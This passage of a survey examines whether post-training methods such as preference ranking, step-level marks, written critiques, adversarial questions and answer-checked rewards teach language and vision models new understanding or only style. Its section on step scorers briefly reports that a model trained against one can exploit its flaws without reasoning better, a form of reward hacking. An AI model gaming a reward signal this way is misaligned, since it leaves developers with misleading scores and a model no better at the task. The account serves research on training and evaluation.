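Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, object that the hypothesis's supporters had mostly tested chatbot-style questions and judged the answers by preference votes. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked maths problems. On GSM8K, the LIMA copy solved 14.7% and the maths copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers using the LIMA study's instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4%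 of the time and the maths copy 0.24% of the time. Preference votes aren't always this misleading, since they favoured the more accurate copy on questions that take several steps of factual reasoning, but they can't establish that 1,000 general examples are enough.

Raghavendra and colleagues next fine-tuned base models on increasing numbers of examples, from 100 up to 10,000 where available. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b). If b were 5, for instance, ten times as much data would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The pattern held for maths, multi-step questions, coding and instruction following, and across several model families.

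To see what was improving, the researchers collected the wrong answers from Llama 3 8B before training and after training on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. GPT-4o checked each answer for format errors, reasoning errors and, in maths, calculation errors, and could mark more than one type. Format errors levelled off after about 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling.

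The total number of mistakes closely followed the number of reasoning errors, with an r² of 0.98 for maths and 0.99 for multi-step questions. (An r² of 1 would mean that all the points lie on a straight line.) These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they seem to rest on only four versions of the model, and because both counts fall as the data grows. Format errors also followed the total, with an r² of 0.93 for maths and 0.83 for multi-step questions. The levelling off of format errors is better evidence, because if a model has already learned the format and its answers keep getting better, it must be improving at something else.

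In another experiment, Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether post-training helps a model use facts that were not in its training data. They collected 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's training data ended, such as Miley Cyrus having Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. For each event they wrote a direct question and one that needed a further step, such as who that artist's father is. With the relevant event in the prompt, the base model correctly answered 34 of the 100 two-step questions. A copy that was first trained to imitate multi-step reasoning, on data with none of the new events, correctly answered 71.

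Some of that gap comes from format, since the base model got only 49 of the direct questions right even though the prompt contained the answers. A copy trained on LIMA's examples, which should have fixed most format problems, answered 48 of the two-step questions correctly. That leaves 23 questions where training on reasoning helped and training in a general assistant style did not. This looks like better comprehension in the sense used here, since the facts were new and the model had to combine them with what it had already learned.

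All this training was supervised fine-tuning. The results are evidence against the hypothesis as a claim about post-training in general, but they don't show that human preferences teach reasoning. Raghavendra and colleagues left RLHF to future work.

Higher accuracy doesn't prove that a model has gained a new ability, because training may only have made a rare correct answer common. Li and Liu (2026) call this elicitation in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. They use "creation" for training that enables a model to produce something the base model practically could not with a given budget of samples and computation. They argue that the type of training doesn't determine which one occurs. Imitation can pass on solutions from a stronger model that the base model would never have found, while reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty mostly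 makes existing answers more common.

Under the reweighting formula for RLHF, even a very rare answer can become the usual one, so drawing out an existing ability can easily look like creating a new one. To tell them apart, researchers have to sample the base model many times and check whether the answer ever appears. Li and Liu accept that the boundary between the two depends on how many samples researchers are willing to draw.

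### Measuring superficiality in bits

Much of this disagreement comes from the words "knowledge" and "capabilities", which Zhou and colleagues never defined precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. The complexity of a task T at performance δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program P that performs at least that well:

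C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A conditional version, C(T, δ | θ), lets the program use a model's weights, θ, without counting them towards its length. Subtracting it from C(T, δ) gives the amount of information the model holds about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that many useful tasks need a very long program from scratch but only a short one with a pretrained model.

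No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built many programs and recorded the length and score of each. Some contain a prompt, some a few training examples and the code to fine-tune on them, and others small additions to the weights. The model compresses any text in the program, so each token adds only its surprisal in bits to the length, and predictable text adds almost nothing.

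On GSM8K, the base models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems unaided. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%, a gain of more than 42 percentage points. The script that runs the model takes up well over half of that program, which leaves less than 200 bytes for anything about maths. A program of 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) reached 78.4%, about six points higher, and much longer programs hardly improved on that.

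Nobody knows how long a program would have to be without a pretrained model. As the nearest comparison, Vergara-Browne and colleagues gave the same treatment to a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with random weights. Its best score was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version.

The definition settles some of the earlier disputes. Small training sets, small changes to the weights and clever prompts are all ways of writing a short program, so they are one argument for the hypothesis rather than three. The definition also reconciles Zhou and colleagues with Raghavendra and colleagues. A few examples can take a model most of the way to its best score while the last few points still need far more data, so the answer depends on the target score. The definition somewhat weakens Chen and colleagues' argument from the final layer, because retraining that layer takes a long program and still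 gives a poor score, while shorter programs that also affect the earlier layers do much better. An ability that can't be added by retraining the final layer is therefore not necessarily hard to add.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program must be to count as superficial. The program lengths they report are upper bounds, and some are probably very loose. Before post-training, SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its best GSM8K score, 58.4%, only with a program of about 5 × 10^10 bits. That is roughly the size of the model's weights, so the program in effect replaced the model. Yet the maths data used for fine-tuning compresses to about 3 × 10^7 bits, so a program that contained the data and repeated the training should be over a thousand times shorter.

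After post-training, SmolLM3 reached 82.8%, and making the program longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret this to mean that post-training makes what pretraining supplied much easier to reach. But the best score also rose by 24 points, which easier access alone does not explain unless the search missed better programs for the base model. They also note that the post-training data included GSM8K material. Olmo 3's post-training also included automatically checked rewards, so this is again evidence about post-training as a whole.

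A short program is not necessarily trivial. It could connect a question to a deep understanding of arithmetic or to a store of memorised solutions, and its length would not show which. The measure also excludes the effort of finding the program, which might take thousands of human judgments.

The same way of counting gives an upper limit on what those judgments can contribute. Ranking nine answers gives at most log₂(9!), or 18.5 bits, so the rankings for InstructGPT's 33,000 or so prompts contained at most about 76 kilobytes. A plain-text essay of some 12,000 words is that size, while Olmo 3's pretraining text runs to more than 20 terabytes. Rankings on that scale can't supply more than a tiny fraction of what a model knows about the world. They could still greatly change how it uses that knowledge, since a 545-byte program was enough to more than double Olmo 3's maths score.

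## Critiques, marked steps, adversarial questions and automatic checks

A contractor who ranks one account of the Moon's phases above another doesn't show where the worse one goes wrong. People can give more specific feedback by marking the faulty step, explaining the fault in words or writing questions that the model tends to get wrong. All of this takes longer than ranking, while a program can check a final answer without taking up anyone's time. The extra work is worthwhile only if it teaches a model something that rankings and automatic checks do not.

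### Marking the first wrong step

GSM8K's word problems suit a comparison of these signals, because a program can check the answer and a person can check the working. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a problem, a correct solution and a model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it contained false information or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

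Uesato and colleagues used these labels to train a step scorer, usually called a process reward model, which estimates after each step how likely the solution is to be correct so far. They also trained an answer scorer, which learned only from whether each solution's final answer matched the key. At test time, the solver wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The system added up the scores of all solutions with the same final answer, picked the answer with the highest total and returned the highest-scoring solution that reached it.

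| How the system chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Answer scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Step scorer | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The same solver, fine-tuned to imitate human-written solutions, wrote the solutions in all three rows. Either scorer helped a great deal, but the human marks added very little beyond the answer key. The figures for wrong steps come from 200 solutions per method, so the gap between 4.4% and 3.5% is about two solutions. The step scorer also started from the answer scorer's weights, so it had learned from the answer key too. When Uesato and colleagues then trained the solver with each scorer, the results were again nearly the same.

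The answer scorer did well because it had learned to check steps. Its judgments of individual steps matched the human marks 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer.

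Imitating written solutions made a larger difference than marking steps. Uesato and colleagues trained another solver by rewarding correct final answers, and showed it only five human solutions, as examples in a prompt. It got 23.5% of the answers wrong, close to the imitating solver's 22.3%, but 19.8% of its correct answers contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% for the imitating solver. For example, when asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he uses six a day, it explained that there are two days in a day but still gave the right answer, 12.

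None of these differences carried over to new material. On introductory algebra problems from another dataset, every method had an error rate between 60% and 70%, with no clear pattern by type of feedback.

### Harder problems and many more marks

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more human work. At OpenAI, labellers marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. They rated steps positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were technically valid but unhelpful or slightly misleading. They knew the correct final answer but did not see a worked solution, and for most of the project they stopped at the first negative step.

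The team mostly gave the labellers solutions that the current step scorer rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The scorer must have missed at least one mistake in each of these, so labelling them was likely to improve the scorer. A smaller experiment suggested that choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

A solution's score was the product of the probabilities that each step was correct, so one doubtful step could lower it sharply. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82, but if one of them drops to 20%, the score falls to 0.17.

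The step scorer picked one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems that it had not trained on, and 78.2% of its picks were correct. It was also tested on physics, chemistry, calculus and contest mathematics questions from exams released after the model's pretraining data. Choosing among 100 solutions to each question, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the answer scorer and 61.3% for a majority vote. These questions were new in subject as well as wording, so the scorer had learned more than how to recognise familiar problems.

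However, Lightman and colleagues never trained the solver on these marks, so the 78.2% measures how well the scorer recognised good solutions and is not evidence that the solver understood more mathematics. The solver succeeded in only 0.1% of its attempts at one trigonometry problem. At that rate, 1,860 attempts have about an 84% chance of including at least one correct solution, and the scorer found one. The solver could already solve the problem, but too rarely to be of much use without the scorer.

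The scorers had trained on different solutions, so the comparison between them also needed a check. Lightman and colleagues used the large step scorer instead of human labellers to label solutions, and trained smaller scorers on identical sets of them. Step labels produced better scorers than final-answer labels at every quantity of data. Part of the advantage came from more careful labelling, since the large scorer's overall verdicts were also better training labels than those from the answer key, which count a solution as correct if its answer is right, even when the reasoning is faulty. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues found almost no difference between step and final-answer labels because that study had too few human marks.

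The step scorer still missed some mistakes. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, two of Bob's six balls are the colour she moved, so the answer is one third. The solution counted only one of the two and answered one sixth, and the scorer did not detect the error.

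### Finding errors and choosing answers

Later work separated two abilities that these experiments had partly combined. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained similar step scorers on three kinds of label: human marks released by OpenAI, another language model's marks, and the results of trial completions. In trial completions, a model finishes the solution eight times from a given step, and the step counts as correct if any attempt reaches the right answer.

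They then used the ProcessBench benchmark to test whether each scorer could find the first error in a solution, or recognise that there was none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a scorer's accuracy on faulty solutions and on correct ones. On GSM8K problems, for example, the scorer trained on human marks located the first error in 53.1% of faulty solutions and passed 95.3% of correct ones, which gives an F1 of 68.2. They separately measured how often each scorer, given eight solutions, picked one with the right answer.

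| Labels | Training samples | Finding the first error (F1) | Right answer chosen from eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human marks | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Another model's marks | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Trial completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

The human marks were best for finding errors, with less than a third of the data. On olympiad problems, their F1 was 50.7, compared with 19.4 for trial completions, even though people had marked only the easier MATH problems. A weakness of trial completions is that a model can make a mistake and recover from it, or make two mistakes that cancel out.

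Yet the scorer trained on human marks was worst at choosing answers, and a majority vote beat all three with 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the test, which gives full credit to solutions that reach the right number through bad reasoning, so rejecting them does not improve a scorer's result. A study that measures only final answers could therefore conclude that human marks are useless even when they have made a scorer better at checking reasoning.

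People may not be necessary for that either. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write a check of every step before giving a verdict on the whole solution, and rewarded only the verdict. In one example, a solution states that zero raised to a huge power is 1, because any positive number raised to the power zero is 1. The model writes that the solution has swapped the base and the exponent. If such checks lead to correct verdicts, the training makes them more common without anyone marking a step.

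Their argument for why this works uses a lower bound on the information that the written check must contain about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ initial uncertainty about the verdict − h(error rate) − uncertainty left once the steps are known

Here h is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with that probability. Suppose the model has no idea of the verdict before it writes the check, so its initial uncertainty is one bit. If it is wrong 10% of the time after writing it, h is 0.47 bits. If knowing which steps are correct settles the verdict, the last term is zero, and the check must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. When the model can guess the verdict from the style of a solution, the initial uncertainty is small and the bound guarantees little.

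Training on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong overall raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's F1 on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. The scorer trained on human marks had reached 56.5, but the comparison is unfair to the human labels because the newer model already scored higher before this training and could reason in writing, while the older scorer had to produce a number directly. The comparison also doesn't include a version of the newer model trained on human marks.

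The gain was also much smaller when Fan and colleagues tested the method on transcripts of AI agents using tools, where the same model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent can often succeed despite a bad step, so the outcome is weaker evidence of whether each step was right. Human marks are probably most useful for tasks like this, although they are harder to give.

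Improving a step scorer does not guarantee that a model trained with it will solve problems better. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly against a step scorer can exploit the scorer's flaws without reasoning any better. The same over-optimization affects ordinary reward models.

### Comments instead of scores

Written feedback can also contain information that applies beyond the answer being judged. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, using a two-player game. One player, the learner, steered a robot to collect coloured shapes, and the other, who could see what each shape was worth, sent comments after every round. If the learner collects a pink square and a yellow circle and reads "Good job", either object could be the valuable one. A comment that pink squares are valuable tells the learner which it was, and also helps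 in rounds where the objects are in different places.

Sumers and colleagues turned each comment into a positivity score and a list of the features it referred to. They then used linear regression to estimate the value of each feature, which spread praise for a whole round across everything the learner had collected. Artificial learners built this way learned from real people's comments, and the best performed nearly as well as human learners. The 104 human teachers tended to describe the shapes early on and turn to simple praise or criticism once the learner was doing well. A score may therefore be enough for a learner that already has the right idea, while one that lacks it needs an explanation. The game had only a few colours and shapes, and the researchers supplied the list of features in advance, so it is weak evidence of how a language model would form a new concept.

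*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators read a model's summary and described its most important fault, such as a missing point or a factual error. A language model wrote five revisions based on the comment and picked the one that seemed to follow it best. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce the chosen revision from the original post alone, without the annotator's comment.

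The method requires a model that can already use a comment. Scheurer and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3 models to delete specific offensive words from a sentence and leave the rest unchanged. The largest model did this perfectly 38.5% of the time, a 6.7-billion-parameter model 8.2% and the smallest 1.2%. Comments are therefore little use for teaching language understanding from scratch, because a model must already understand a good deal to benefit from them.

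With up to 5,000 comments, training on the revisions worked at least as well as training on human-written summaries. Scheurer and colleagues also combined comments with scores. They drew 64 summaries from the model trained on revisions and picked one using a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The combination did better than either kind of feedback alone, and evaluators preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 50.8% of the time, roughly a tie.

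That is good evidence that comments and comparisons provide different information. It is weaker evidence of comprehension, because evaluators only said which summary they preferred. When the researchers compared ways to choose a revision, the model's choice beat a random one 56% of the time, while the longest revision did so 65% of the time. Longer summaries can cover more of a post, but they can also only look more thorough. A fairer test would ask questions about each post that a reader could answer from the summary only if it were accurate.

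### Training a model to criticise proofs

A model can also learn to write the critiques. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that many mathematical tasks require a proof and have no final number to check against an answer key. Models trained on final answers had become much better at reaching them, but still tended to accept invalid proofs, even ones with obvious gaps.

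The team had mathematicians score model-written proofs as 1 for complete and rigorous, 0.5 for sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for fundamentally flawed. The team trained a critic to list the problems in a proof and predict the mathematician's score. The critic's reward was one minus the gap between the two scores, so predicting 0.5 for a proof scored 0 earned 0.5.

This reward was flawed because a critic that gave a bad proof the right score earned full marks even if every problem it listed was imaginary. So the mathematicians also scored the critiques, and the team trained another model to judge whether the listed problems were real and justified the score. After the critic trained with an extra reward based on these judgments, the average quality of its critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. These figures come from the same model that supplied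 the extra reward, so they may overstate the improvement.

The critic then served as the reward model for a prover, which wrote a proof followed by a critique of its own work. Its reward, provided that it kept to the required format, was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score × quality of its critique)

A prover that writes a worthless proof can earn 0.24 out of a maximum reward of 1 if it accurately explains why the proof fails, but it earns nothing if it gives the proof full marks. It can earn the full reward only with a correct proof that it also judges correctly, so the best strategy is to find and repair mistakes before finishing.

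The finished system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs. On problems it failed to solve, the system usually identified real faults in its own attempts. It had to find faults in new proofs without a reference solution, which is hard to do by matching surface patterns. These results are therefore some of the better evidence that feedback on reasoning can improve how a model evaluates an argument.

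Training began with the mathematicians' scores, but in the last two rounds, many critiques of each proof, checked by further models, replaced those scores entirely. The contest results also relied on extensive search. For the hardest problems, the system kept 64 proofs at a time, wrote 64 critiques of each and revised the proofs for up to 16 rounds. The results therefore don't show how much the mathematicians' scores contributed.

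### Explaining an implied meaning

Feedback on reasoning can also help outside mathematics. Suppose someone asks "Can you make a cake?" and hears "Can birds fly?" in reply. The reply means yes, but a label of "yes" leaves out how the question about birds implies it. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) added an explanation to each label. They trained three models of one to two billion parameters either to imitate the correct explanation and answer or, using DPO, to prefer them to an incorrect pair.

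Models trained on explanations as well as labels were 11.1 percentage points more accurate at recognising implied answers than models trained on labels alone. They also did 16.1% better on tasks they had not been trained on, such as recognising a sentence's hidden assumptions or working out what a word like "here" refers to. The second gain matters more, because a model that had learned only the typical form of indirect answers would have been unlikely to improve on the other tasks.

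With labels alone, DPO worked better than imitation. When the data included explanations, imitation usually worked better, and one of the three models did slightly worse under DPO than it had with labels alone. DPO may have taught the models mainly to avoid the incorrect explanations, whose wording came from 50 templates a linguist had written.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the correct explanations after seeing the correct label, so humans contributed only the original labels for part of the data, the templates and a check of some samples. The study shows that a model can learn more from explanations than from labels, but a stronger language model supplied most of the explanations. The largest benefit came from imitation, so the study gives little support to the idea that models learn to infer implied meanings from preferences.

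### Questions written to make a model fail

People can look for questions that expose what a model hasn't understood, instead of judging its answers. In a typical reading-comprehension test, the model reads a passage and marks the words that answer a question. Models could often do this by finding the sentence that shared the most words with the question. Given the passage "Ada beat Ben in the 2019 final", a model that looks for a name near "2019" may answer "Ada" when asked who came second in 2019.

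In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) built this search for weaknesses into the collection of training data. An annotator read a passage, wrote a question and marked the answer, while a model tried to answer the same question. The annotator won if the model's answer overlapped too little with their own. The researchers collected 36,000 questions this way, against three models of increasing strength.

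Training on questions written to fool one model also helped with questions written to fool another. After ordinary training, RoBERTa, the strongest of the three models, failed many of the questions that people had written to fool it. Training on questions written against the much weaker BiDAF raised its word-overlap score on those failed questions to 39.9 out of 100, nearly as high as the 41.0 it reached after training on questions written against RoBERTa itself. Models trained on adversarial questions also did well on ordinary ones, though less well when the questions had been written against a stronger model.

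But people who write adversarial questions may also choose different topics or work more carefully. To control for this, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, randomly assigned workers to write either questions meant to fool a model or ordinary questions. Compared with models trained on the ordinary questions, models trained on the adversarial ones usually did better on other adversarial tests but worse on a varied collection of tests from other sources.

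This result counts against the claim that adversarial questions teach comprehension, because comprehension should help most on unfamiliar material. The likely reason for the result is that people trying to defeat a model reuse whatever works, so the training data contains too many questions of a few unusual kinds. The models were tiny by current standards and learned only to mark answers in a passage, so larger assistants might learn more general lessons from the same questions. Adversarial questions are still clearly useful for testing, because they reveal failures that an ordinary test would miss.

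### Rewards from an answer key

Automatically checked rewards give a model almost no information per answer, one point if it is right and none if it is wrong, but they let the model practise on an enormous scale. According to *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, the *RLHF Book*, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were the first models to use this approach successfully, and developers may train a model on the same problems hundreds or thousands of times.

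The common algorithms compare each solution's reward with the average for the same problem. If a model solves a problem in 4 of 16 attempts, the average reward is 0.25, so a correct solution scores 0.75 above the average and a wrong one 0.25 below. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Because a model learns nothing from problems it always fails, checked rewards are unlikely to teach it something completely beyond its ability, unless practice on easier problems also improves its attempts at harder ones.

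DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows how far a model can get without human judgments. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained it from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on problems with checkable answers, with no supervised fine-tuning first. The rewards depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the required format. Its single-attempt accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, its solutions became longer and it began to revisit earlier steps, although nobody had given it examples of this to imitate. Its solutions also mixed languages and were hard to read, which DeepSeek corrected in the final R1 model with further training.

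No preference training described so far has produced a comparable gain in mathematics. Because such a large improvement is possible without human feedback, it is also risky to credit human feedback with the reasoning ability of later assistants. But the base model had learned from a huge amount of human writing, including worked mathematics, so it may already have had much of this ability.

### One attempt or hundreds

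In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for that existing ability by giving the base models many more attempts. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. With one attempt, models rewarded for answers that passed a check did better than their base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models usually caught up and then overtook them.

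For example, suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of its attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the easier problem 95% of the time and never solves the harder one. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 47.5%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model has a better than 99% chance of solving each at least once, while the trained model still never solves the harder one.

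Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made existing solutions more likely and could narrow the range of problems a model could solve. But they found that imitating a stronger model's solutions could add new ways of reasoning. This fits the reweighting formula for RLHF, under which training can make a rare answer common but can't produce one the model would never write.

Pass@k can exaggerate a base model's ability, though. Answers in the American competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have about a 23% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 256 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt only if a language model also judged its reasoning correct. By this measure, the trained model they tested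 stayed ahead of its base model on recent competition problems however many attempts they allowed. Their conclusion depends on the judge's accuracy, and such judges do miss errors.

Another reply was that the training had been too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of tasks. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model had failed in every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest, as one would expect if the training had added something. However, the starting model had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the experiment shows only that long practice can extend an ability acquired partly by imitation, not that it can extend what a model learned from pretraining alone.

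The two sides partly disagree about what to count. Going from 16% to 47.5% is an improvement for someone who needs a right answer and can't recognise one among 256. Pass@k can't show whether comprehension also improved, because it doesn't measure how well the gain holds up when questions are reworded or which internal states lead to the answer.

### A rise that nobody outside can explain

Recent scores on abstract puzzles raise the same problem of attribution on a larger scale. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so recalling facts helps little. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, verified scores of 3.0% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 and 92.5% for its GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

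The rise of almost 90 points in 14 months is far too large to come from a change of style. A program marks the grids, so sounding confident doesn't raise a model's score. Whatever caused the rise, the newer system is much better at finding and applying an unfamiliar rule, at least in puzzles of this type.

The scores do not show whether human feedback contributed to the result. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained the two models in enough detail to separate the effects of pretraining, imitation, human judgments and checked rewards. The models may also differ in how long they reason before answering. Programs can easily generate and check grid puzzles, so developers could give a model a lot of relevant practice without any human ratings.

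## Experiments in which human judgments reshape representations

Researchers can train a network on a known set of human judgments and examine how its activations change, to see whether the judgments build new internal states or only change how the network uses the ones it has. Test scores can't distinguish between the two. The best-controlled experiments of this kind have used photographs and an artificial language. They show what human judgments can do to a network, but they are weaker evidence about what RLHF does to a chatbot.

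### Comparing how two systems group things

Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by how similarly each treats the same pairs of items. Researchers score the similarity of every pair in one system, do the same for the other, and correlate the two sets of scores. For a model, two items are similar if they produce similar activations. For a person, researchers can use similarity ratings or patterns of brain activity. This method avoids having to match individual neurons. Researchers can't do that between two networks, because the networks may differ in size and a given neuron will do different jobs in each, and comparing a network with a brain is even harder.

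Take pictures of a crescent Moon, the Sun and a banana, with made-up similarities between 0 and 1:

| Pair | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescent Moon and Sun | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Crescent Moon and banana | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Sun and banana | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Model A seems to rate the pairs by shape, and its list has a correlation of −0.40 with the person's. Model B puts the pairs in the same order as the person, and its correlation is 0.92. Three pairs are far too few for a real study, but the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of items, and 288 items give 41,328.

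A high correlation shows that two systems group things similarly, but not that the model uses this grouping to produce its answers.

### Training vision models on human similarity judgments

Vision models are fairly good at telling which dogs look alike, but much worse at capturing broader relations, such as dogs and fish both being animals. In one image classifier, pictures of lizards had activations close to those of some plants and fruits, because the colours, textures or backgrounds were similar. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) used human judgments to correct this weakness.

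The judgments came from an odd-one-out task, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. Someone who sees a banana, the Moon and the Sun and picks the banana has implied that the Moon and the Sun are the most similar pair. A model's choice is the picture left over after pairing the two with the most similar activations. Random guessing would match the person's choice a third of the time.

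People can't judge enough triplets to retrain a large model, so the researchers built a stand-in for human judges, much as RLHF developers build a reward model. They fitted a linear transformation of a large pretrained vision model's activations to an existing set of human choices. On test items, this "teacher" matched 61.7% of people's choices. People disagree with one another too much for any model to exceed about 66.7%.

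The researchers then used the teacher's activations to sort ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, into clusters. They drew triplets from these clusters so that two of the pictures were usually more closely related to each other than to the third. The teacher assigned a probability to each possible choice in a triplet, and the researchers fine-tuned other vision models, the "students", to give the same probabilities. This method let them generate as many training examples as the students needed from a limited set of human choices.

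The students' activations changed roughly in line with how people classify things. Pictures of the same kind of object moved closer together, and pictures from the same broader category, such as animals, moved somewhat closer. Pictures from different broad categories moved apart, so the lizards ended up near other animals and further from the fruit. Students that started with very different representations also became more alike.

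To test the result, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected a new set of human judgments. On triplets from three broadly different categories, the original models matched people's choices 36% to 57% of the time, and the retrained models 66% to 69%. People agreed with one another only 62% of the time. The models could exceed that rate because they were scored against the majority's choice, which any one person often misses. The retrained models also tended to be less certain about the triplets that took people longer to judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a post-trained general assistant, did substantially worse than the retrained models, so ordinary post-training had not produced the same grouping.

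The tests with objectively correct labels matter more than agreement with people about which pictures belong together. Such agreement isn't comprehension in itself, since people could share a mistaken way of grouping things. In one test, a simple classifier had to learn to recognise each class from the model's activations for a single labelled picture. Retraining improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and multiplied one model's accuracy on pictures of pets by 2.7.

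The retrained models also classified unfamiliar pictures more accurately. Accuracy rose for every type of model when the training and test pictures came from different subgroups of the same category, as if a model learned "dog" from terriers and then had to recognise poodles. It also rose, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on photographs that people recognise but models tend to get wrong. By the definition used here, this looks like a gain in comprehension, because the improvement carried over to changed material and came with a known change in the internal states that the classifier relied on.

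It is less clear how much of this was new to the models. An earlier paper, *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022), found that a linear transformation trained on odd-one-out choices also improved the match with people on new pictures and in a different task. A linear transformation can stretch some differences between activations and shrink others, but it can't add information about a picture. The teacher must therefore already have represented most of the information it needed about lizards, and the human choices changed which differences it emphasised.

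How strongly a representation emphasises a feature affects what a classifier can learn from few examples. If the features that lizards share with other animals are weakly represented, a classifier trained on one labelled lizard may learn to detect green leaves instead. Once human judgments have made those features more prominent, one example may be enough. Human judgments can therefore improve a representation by reorganising information it already contains. This goes beyond a change of style but does not teach the model new facts.

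Some of the students' improvement may also have come from the teacher's pretraining, because a large vision model can pass on useful distinctions that no human judge supplied. Comparing each student before and after retraining doesn't separate this effect from that of the human judgments.

These judgments are probably also better training data than ratings of a chatbot's answers, which depend partly on style. Someone comparing three photographs is judging the relation the model is supposed to learn.

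### Marking what a model should ignore

People can also correct a model's reasons for an answer. Suppose a network learns to detect a lung disease from X-rays, but most of the sick patients in its training data came from one hospital, which stamps its name in the corner of every image. The network could score well by relying on the stamp. Labelling more images from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem, because the stamp would still predict the disease.

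In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) had people correct the network's explanations. The network produces a map of the parts of an image that most affected its answer. A person marks any part that should not matter, such as the stamp, and the researchers retrain the network to rely on it less. One way to do this, from work in 2017, adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

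λ × sum over marked pixels of (sensitivity of the prediction to that pixel)²

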